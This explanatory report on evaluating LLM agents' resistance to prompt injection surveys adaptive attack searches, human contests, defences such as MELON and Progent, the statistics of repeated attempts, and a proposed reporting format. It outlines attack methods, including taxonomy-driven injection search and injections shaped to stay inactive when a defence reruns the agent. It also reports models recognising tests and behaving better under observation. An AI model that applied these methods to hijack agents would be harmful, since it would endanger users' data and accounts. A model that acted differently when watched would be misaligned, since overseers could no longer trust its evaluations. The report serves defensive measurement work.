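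The gain was smaller on *AgentDojo*, where successes rose from 443 to 633 of 2,040 cases (22% to 31%). The starting injections there were already fairly strong, the program had at most seven rounds per disguise, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewrote the text. Guardrails reduced the gain further. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revision raised the ASR only from 15.3% to 18.8% with delimiters around tool output, and from 12.7% to 14.9% when the user's request was repeated. With a filter on which tools the agent could use, the ASR was 0.4% with or without revision.

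### Searching by technique

AutoPI, the attack program whose successful injections had a median of 31 words, starts from a taxonomy of six classes of injection, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The taxonomy makes it try different ideas, whereas a program that rewrites whatever nearly worked may keep returning to the same one. For each scenario, a language model writes one short injection for every sub-technique. When an injection fails, the same model diagnoses the failure, for example that the agent treated the text as data or found it out of place, and writes up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique. With one fixed injection at the start, this makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario.

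Damianakis and Psounis compared different uses of these steps on *AgentDojo*, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

| Search | Attempts per scenario | ASR | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's fixed injection | 1 | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| One injection per sub-technique | up to 133 | 24.4% | 26 of 34 |
| The same, with revisions | up to 529 | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| Revisions of the fixed injection only | up to 601 | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |

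Improving one good injection broke more scenarios, but working through the taxonomy found more kinds of weakness. A developer who saw only the 68.2% figure would know the agent is easy to attack but might fix only the techniques behind that figure. To see what else needs fixing, the developer would also need the technique count, which Damianakis and Psounis call coverage.

Coverage has its own bias in AutoPI's favor, because AutoPI writes its injections from the same taxonomy that the count uses. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had every attacker's injections labelled from the text alone, and compared equal numbers of successes. AutoPI's lead shrank, with 22.9 techniques to the best rival program's 20.4. The rivals' successful injections were also more alike than AutoPI's. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's contained a claim of authority. This doesn't prove that authority works better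 than other framings, because Climbing the Hill learned to repeat whatever had succeeded in training.

Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted almost as well when the attacker could adapt and retry. The fixed injection succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and up to 529 attempts raised this to only 6. But Qwen3.6-35B wrote the injections, so a more capable attacker might have done better.

### Published defences under stronger attacks

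*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who ask a model for harmful content. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

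*AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against delimiters and a repeated user request. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Against Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. PIGuard did best among the filters, but the search still got past both it and the agent 71% of the time. Against three other filters, including Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's detector, the search succeeded more than 90% of the time.

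Delimiters and repetition are the same types of guardrail that seemed to hold up against *IterInject*. The two studies don't conflict directly, because they used different target models. Their attackers were also very different. In the more successful search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections and a separate model scored each failure from 1 to 10, so the search could build on near misses. Against filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually wouldn't.

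Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and flags an injection if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% when it could use that information to write injections that stayed inactive in the second run.

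Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents and together beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A scenario counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded, so these figures compare a crowd with a single program.

Progent, which limits the agent's actions with rules outside the model, did better in its developers' own tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when the developers attacked the language model that updates Progent's rules, they succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o. But these attacks targeted only that component, and the value-changing injections that Zhang and colleagues used mostly got past Progent.

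### A stronger attacker against newer models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test, in which 16 AI agents attacked each scenario together. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could look up one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320 per scenario.

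There were 100 scenarios, and in each the attacker wanted one tool call that had nothing to do with the user's task. In one example, the user books a tutoring session and the injection asks the agent to record someone's blood pressure. This table gives the share of scenarios in which the target never made the attacker's call:

| Target | 150 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts by Gemini 4 Argon |
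|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared perfectly resistant to weaker attackers, but not when Argon itself was the attacker. Reports of resistance should therefore state the attacker's model and number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that Argon was better than the weaker attackers at presenting the unwanted call as something the user's task depended on, and at wording it to avoid suspicion. Both are forms of the tailoring and routine framing that had worked on older models.

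Attackers also learned from one scenario to the next. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no prepared list of strategies, the model resisted in 35% of scenarios. This fell to 5% when the program could add each successful strategy to the list as it went. A test that starts afresh with every scenario may greatly underestimate an attacker who reuses strategies that worked earlier.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless demands, to test whether a model takes account of where an instruction comes from, rather than whether it recognizes danger. A model that would record a blood pressure might still refuse to send money or passwords. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test on *AgentDojo* with those protections on, GLM-5.3's attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

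### What public competitions add

Human attackers can think of attacks that an automated search may never try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Roughly 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, made an agent break a rule. But on a subset of the contest's material, ten tries produced nearly 100% of the targeted violations on most models.

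The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran had a similar overall success rate, with 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts (3.2%). Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended. The organisers found attack templates that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. A few skilled participants probably account for much of the total, which makes the average rate a poor guide to what an expert can do.

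Once a contest ends, its attacks become another fixed set that no longer adapts. Kurakin and colleagues note that replayed attacks from this contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But new attacks succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

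1 − (1 − p)^k

In the 2026 contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula needs the same p in every scenario, and putting an average into it can badly mislead. Suppose p is 0 in half of the scenarios and 0.2 in the other half. The average is 0.1, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will succeed in

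1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of scenarios. But the first half can never fail, and in the second half the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The true result is

½ × 0 + ½ × 89% ≈ 45%

It can never pass 50%, however often the attacker tries. The error always goes in this direction, because each extra attempt adds less in a scenario that is already easy to break. To avoid this error, a tester should run k attempts in every scenario and count how many are broken.

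The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a test in January 2025, on an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers five demands, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every case, 25 attempts would have succeeded in practically all of them.

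The resistance in the other fifth of cases was fairly solid. An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail 25 times in a row only 7% of the time, so most of the attacks that never succeeded must have had much lower chances, perhaps zero. But CAISI repeated the same attacks and relied on the model's random variation to change the outcome. Revised attacks might have succeeded in some of these cases.

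When the attacker learns from failure, p can rise from one attempt to the next, and the formula may then underestimate the attacker's success. Gemini 4 Argon's attacks on its own model broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A constant chance of success per attempt would imply about 26% by attempt 320, and differences between scenarios should make that figure lower still. The gap suggests that the later attempts were better than the earlier ones, although with only 34 successes it could be due to chance.

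### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

A large collection of successful attacks may consist of thousands of wordings of one idea, so its size alone doesn't show that testing was thorough. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026), a story about the *PIPETTE* research, reported that agents trained on more attacks ended up easier to hijack.

In a study by He and colleagues, two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, targeted Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one version of the model to resist each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. Against whichever of the three worked best, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 47.5% of cases, and the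 version trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 27.5%.

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, which varied the model and the training method. But each test had only 40 cases, which the researchers had picked as known weak spots. The main result is 19 failures against 11, a gap that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1 by Fisher's exact test). In the other three set-ups, the versions differed by one or two cases. The study shows that a larger collection doesn't always produce a better defence, but it's weak evidence that a larger one makes the defence worse.

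There is more direct evidence that the attack programs repeat themselves. He et al. used a language model to describe how each injection diverted the agent, reduced the descriptions to a small set of strategies, and scored how well these strategies explained attacks from *ChatInject*, which neither program had seen. The score stopped rising early for both programs, although they kept finding successful attacks. Both had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their program could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

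The paper's own system rewards the attacker only for strategies that its earlier successes don't explain. After agents were trained on those attacks with a new method, they failed in 0% to 10% of the same 40 cases against an attacker with about 250 adaptive attempts. The models were small, and the change in training method may account for part of the result.

Repetition also distorts test sets. If an agent resists all 900 rewordings of one trick but fails against 30 of 100 injections that use other tricks, its ASR is 3%. The margin of error is small, but the ASR mostly measures resistance to one trick. Removing exact copies, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their contest data, leaves every paraphrase in place. A tester can instead group the injections by technique and calculate an ASR for each group.

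### Which test suits which attacker

Adaptive tests may give attackers information that real attackers often lack. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page often doesn't know which agent will read it, what the user asked for, or whether the attack worked. Damianakis and Psounis add that every failed attempt risks detection, and Dziemian and colleagues consider their contest more permissive than typical real conditions. Wang and colleagues assume a passive attacker who places the text before the agent starts and can't interact with the agent during the task. They still let this attacker know the model and the defence, because a benchmark that relies on the attacker's ignorance measures robustness less reliably.

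An attacker with limited access to the victim's agent can still practice elsewhere. Radware went through several failed versions of its email before one worked, and a criminal could do the same with an ordinary subscription. CAISI's evaluation suggests that such practice helps. Its testers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, used some of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks to develop new attacks, then tried the attacks on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in *AgentDojo*'s other three settings, without any adjustment.

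An attacker can also succeed without feedback by sending the same email to many people. If 10,000 agents read an injection that works 0.5% of the time, about 50 will follow it.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests two of these situations separately. In one, the attacker has up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. In the other, the attacker reuses pages developed against a different agent and never queries the target. The same principle gives a suitable test for each kind of attacker:

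| What the attacker can do | Suitable test | Result to use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant one text and wait | Varied fixed injections, one attempt each | ASR per attempt |
| Send one text to many people | The same | ASR times the number of agents reached |
| Practise on another copy of the agent | Develop attacks on some tasks, then test on new ones | ASR on the new tasks |
| Retry against the target and see its reactions | Adaptive search with a fixed number of attempts | Share of scenarios broken |

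A tester can check whether resistance is consistent across lengths and framings by running a separate adaptive search for each combination of the two. The attacker may change the wording but must keep to the assigned length and framing, and gets the same number of attempts for each combination. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they searched for the best attack at each amount of filler. The tester should try at least two attacking models, since one that writes poor short injections could make an agent seem safer from short attacks than it is.

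## How should partial resistance be reported?

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind paid ChatGPT accounts, scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. Direct injections come from a user trying to override the developer's instructions, while indirect ones are planted in text the model reads. The indirect score is therefore the one that matters for an agent reading strangers' text, but it doesn't show whether the model fails about 3% of the time against every kind of indirect injection, or very often against one kind and almost never against the rest.

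### What OpenAI's percentages count

Cross took the 97.13% from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the same two scores for Sol, and 99.79% and 95.80% for Luna, the model for free accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) explains the measure. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks, generates the injections. The score is the "defender success rate averaged per defender query", meaning the share of queries to the tested model in which the attack failed. If the October scores use the same measure, about 29 in 1,000 indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, the larger model, scored 99.79%, or about 2 successful attacks in 1,000.

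Averaging by query doesn't show how many scenarios are safe. Suppose GPT-Red attacks 100 scenarios ten times each and succeeds in 29 of the 1,000 queries. If all 29 successes fall in three scenarios, the other 97 never failed. If each falls in a different scenario, 29% of scenarios failed at least once. The score is 97.1% in both cases. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the score also isn't the chance of a breach in real use, which depends as well on how often attackers reach the agent and what the agent is allowed to do.

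A high score against GPT-Red may also partly reflect practice against its style. OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them, and extended this approach for GPT-6 Astra. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI wrote half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such split for injections.

Scores from different documents are hard to compare. TechRepublic gives OpenAI's August figures for the older GPT-5.6 models as attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. The October scores correspond to rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, so Luna seems to have become easier to attack, even though OpenAI reported substantial improvements for both in September. The models or the attacks may have changed between documents. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version of a different safety test,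 GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%.

### Attempts and safeguards

OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 fixed attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests. Gray Swan runs the contest in which Dziemian (2026) found no model immune. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

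Repetition alone probably doesn't explain why 8.5% is so much higher than the 0.21% implied by Astra's GPT-Red score. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time. The contest also used different attacks, which were probably less familiar to the model.

Anthropic has published results for different numbers of attempts, with and without added guardrails. Vachhani (2026), in *When Guardrails Fail*, gives them for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also stated the number of attempts and switched off Google's outside protections. The results look very different side by side:

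| Model and test | Attempts | Added guardrails | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, agent swarm | Up to 320 | Off | 34% |

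The six figures can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success all differ. The three Opus rows are more useful because they describe one model on one kind of task. They show that its guardrails helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not. None of the six figures shows whether long or persuasive injections did better than short, plain ones.

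### One weak cell in nine

Suppose a tester runs a crossed design with three lengths and three framings, using the same 100 scenarios in each of the nine cells. These are the invented results:

| | Neutral | Authority | Routine procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 60 words | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 160 words | 2% | 2% | 29% |

The attacks succeeded in 8 × 2 + 29 = 45 of 900 trials, so the average ASR is 5%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be 3.8% to 6.6%. No cell has an ASR in that range, and running more trials would only narrow the interval around 5%.

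The average also depends on which cells the tester chose. For the same agent, it would be 2% with only the two shorter lengths and 11% with only the 160-word injections. An average is useful for predicting total harm if real attacks come in roughly the same mix as the tested ones, but not if attackers have found the weak cell.

An average can also obscure differences between demands. CAISI measured an average attack success rate of 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a demand to download and run a malicious script succeeded often, while a demand to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often. CAISI points out that the data theft matters even at a low success rate, because it would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

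Reporting the worst cell biases the result upward, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. If the true ASR were 5% in all nine cells, the highest result would still average about 8%. A tester who finds a worst cell of 8% should run it again with new scenarios and wordings before reporting a weakness. A result of 29% is much too high for this bias to explain.

### What zero successes can show

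A clean result needs an interval just as much. For results such as Claude Haiku 4.5's 0 successes in 20 trials, Rashidi used the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage that works reasonably well near zero. When there are no successes in n trials, the interval's upper limit is

z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 trials, that is 3.84 / 23.84 ≈ 16.1%.

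A tester who only wants to show that the ASR is below some limit can use a simpler calculation. If the true ASR were 1%, the chance of no successes in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 trials with no successes are therefore enough to support a claim of under 1% with 95% confidence. The Wilson interval requires 381 because it allows for error in both directions.

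| Clean trials | One-sided upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For larger samples, the one-sided limit is close to 3/n. To claim an ASR under 1% in each of nine cells, a tester would need about 300 trials per cell, or 2,700 in all, with no successful attacks.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

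These limits assume independent trials, which repeated runs of one scenario are not. A common correction divides the number of trials n by a factor that grows with the number of runs per scenario, m:

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Suppose a tester runs 15 scenarios 20 times each and no attack succeeds in the 300 trials. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials count as only about 29 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no successful attacks, so they have to take it from a similar test that had some, or cautiously count each scenario once.

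OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, show how much the choice of unit matters. In one test, OpenAI gave an agent 500 emails per run, including 166 attacks by GPT-Red. Across 100 runs, none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Counting every email as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.02% on the attack success rate. But emails in the same run reach the same agent, which may become more suspicious after the first few. Counting runs instead gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of such runs in which the agent would fail at least once.

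In a second test, GPT-Red revised one email at a time in response to the agent's behaviour, and none of its 2,638 attempts in 100 chains succeeded. Both results are strong evidence of resistance to GPT-Red. But people who tested dots by hand found weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change the agents' confirmation rules. Some known vulnerabilities remained at release. OpenAI considered them acceptable because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, and either a very permissive user request or advanced techniques.

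The blogger and software developer Simon Willison describes a similar result from a single scenario. An email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 was given written rules against revealing secrets or obeying commands in emails. People made 6,000 attempts to get a secret from it, and none succeeded. Because the attempts varied, this is good evidence about that assistant, but it is little evidence about one with different tools or rules. Willison still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

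### Errors in judging success

An ASR also reflects errors by the program or model that judges whether each attack succeeded. Rashidi counted a success whenever the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of any action tool. These tools included web search, so an agent that looked up a suspicious address to check it would have counted as hijacked. Rashidi ran the scenarios without injections and found no false successes, but that check can't detect errors that occur only after the agent has read the attacker's address.

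Test scenarios can contain errors too. CAISI's staff had to fix various bugs in *AgentDojo*'s default scenarios before using them.

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the ASR. Let f be the share of resisted attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and m the share of real successes that it misses. Then:

true ASR = (observed ASR − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose that f is 1% and m is 20% for the invented grid. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the worst cell from 29% to about 35% and lowers the other eight from 2% to about 1.3%. The average stays at about 5%, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the errors hardly mattered.

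At very low ASRs, false successes can outnumber real ones. If the true ASR is 0.2%, a judge with the same error rates gives a measured ASR of about 1.2%. Checking flagged trials by hand removes these errors. OpenAI found that single flagged cases in two of its other safety tests of GPT-6 Astra were false positives. But this check can only lower the ASR, so the tester also needs to check a random sample of trials marked as resisted to look for successes that the judge missed.

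### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI looked for signs of this awareness in its models' written reasoning while they worked on simulated versions of its employees' coding tasks. It found them in 2.56% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% with GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra.

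To see how much this might matter for injections, suppose that a model always resists in trials it recognises as tests, and that those trials are otherwise typical. If it recognises a share r of them, then:

ASR in real use = measured ASR / (1 − r)

If r is 8.83%, a measured ASR of 2% becomes 2.2%, which hardly matters. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra often does. If the true r were 80%, the ASR in real use would be 10%.

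The opposite error can also occur, as when Qwen 3.5 obeyed an injection because it thought that was how to pass the test. According to 鲍, OpenAI warns that its models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for injections. If a model ignored a genuine access warning for this reason, the test would record a broken rule, even though the cause was too much suspicion of injections.

A tester can report the share of trials in which the model mentions being tested, and give the ASR with and without those trials. OpenAI made a similar comparison between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol's serious misbehaviour was 36% lower overall, and about 37% lower when OpenAI left out tasks where any of three models had mentioned a test, so the improvement didn't depend on those tasks. For injections, the tester must keep trials in which the model recognised an attack but didn't mention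 being tested, since recognising attacks is part of resisting them.

### A minimum report

A useful report starts with the ASR for every combination of length and framing, with the number of trials and an interval for each. It lists the worst combination separately so readers don't have to search a large table for it. If a combination was tested with several wordings, the report should also show whether one of them produced most of the successes, since the guardrail might then be vulnerable to a particular phrase rather than to the framing.

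The encounter rate shows how many trials tested resistance at all. Outcome categories such as refusal, a failed start and partial harm show how close the agent came to doing damage. Readers can tell which kind of attacker the attack success rate (ASR) applies to from the number of attempts and whether the attacker could revise the injection between them.

The report should include false alarms and ordinary usefulness because a guardrail can easily score well by refusing everything. OpenAI suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. For Auto-review, a second model that checks an agent's commands, OpenAI measured the share of forbidden actions it rejected and the share of 5,000 ordinary employee requests it denied. The same two measurements would suit an injection filter.

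A report of partial resistance should identify the exact model, its reasoning setting, every guardrail and the version of the test. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released, so a model's name alone may not identify which version was tested.

Here is the by-cell part of such a report for the invented grid, counting partial or full harm as a success:

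| | 160 words, routine procedure | Other eight cells together |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 800 |
| Never read the injection | 4 | 32 |
| Read and ignored it | 35 | 475 |
| Refused, with or without telling the user | 20 | 250 |
| Began but did no harm | 12 | 27 |
| Partial harm | 8 | 4 |
| Full harm | 21 | 12 |
| ASR | 29% | 2% |
| 95% interval | 21–39% | 0.6–7.0% in each cell |
| ASR among encounters | 30% | 2% |

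The agent read the injection in 96% of trials in both columns, so the difference isn't due to the agent failing to read it. In the worst cell, the agent at least began the attack in 41% of trials, compared with about 5% elsewhere. If the 12 attacks that it began without causing harm failed only because it lacked the skill to finish them, a more capable model could have an attack success rate of 41% in that cell.

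The rest of the report describes the test as a whole:

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Attempts | One fixed injection per trial, with no revision |
| False alarms | 15 of 500 harmless tool results (3%, interval 1.8–4.9%) |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 84 of 100 with the guardrails, 88 of 100 without |
| Model | Version 3.1, default reasoning setting |
| Guardrails | Written warning, version 2; guard model, version 1.4, threshold 0.5 |
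| Judge | Code that checks the final state of the accounts and files |
| Trials that mention a test | 18 of 900 (2%) |

The guardrails may have made the agent fail a few more ordinary tasks, but the difference between 84 and 88 could easily be chance. The table also shows that nobody has tested this agent against an attacker who retries, and the 29% might be much higher against one who does.

### Choosing one headline number

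Most readers won't study two tables, and journalists will choose one number even if the developer doesn't. A single number also lets a developer set a limit before the test and use it to decide whether to release the agent. The worst cell's ASR is the best choice for an agent that could do serious harm, because it measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker uses the most effective combination tested.

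The main objection to reporting the worst cell is that it rewards developers for testing less. A developer who tests only short injections might report a worst cell of 2%, while another who also tests long ones reports 29% for an identical agent. Worst cells are comparable only when developers test the same cells with similarly strong attacks and the same number of attempts. An outside organisation could set these conditions and add new wordings each round so that developers couldn't train on them.

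The limit should apply to the upper end of the interval. Each of the invented agent's eight quiet cells has an ASR of 2% in 100 trials, which puts the upper end at 7.0%. These cells pass a 10% limit, but each would need slightly more than 200 trials at the same ASR to pass a 5% limit.

The sentence that reports the headline number needs enough context that it won't mislead when quoted alone. For the invented agent, it could read: "With both guardrails on, 29% of single-attempt injections succeeded in the worst of nine combinations of length and framing (95% interval 21–39%; average of all nine, 5%), and the agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks."
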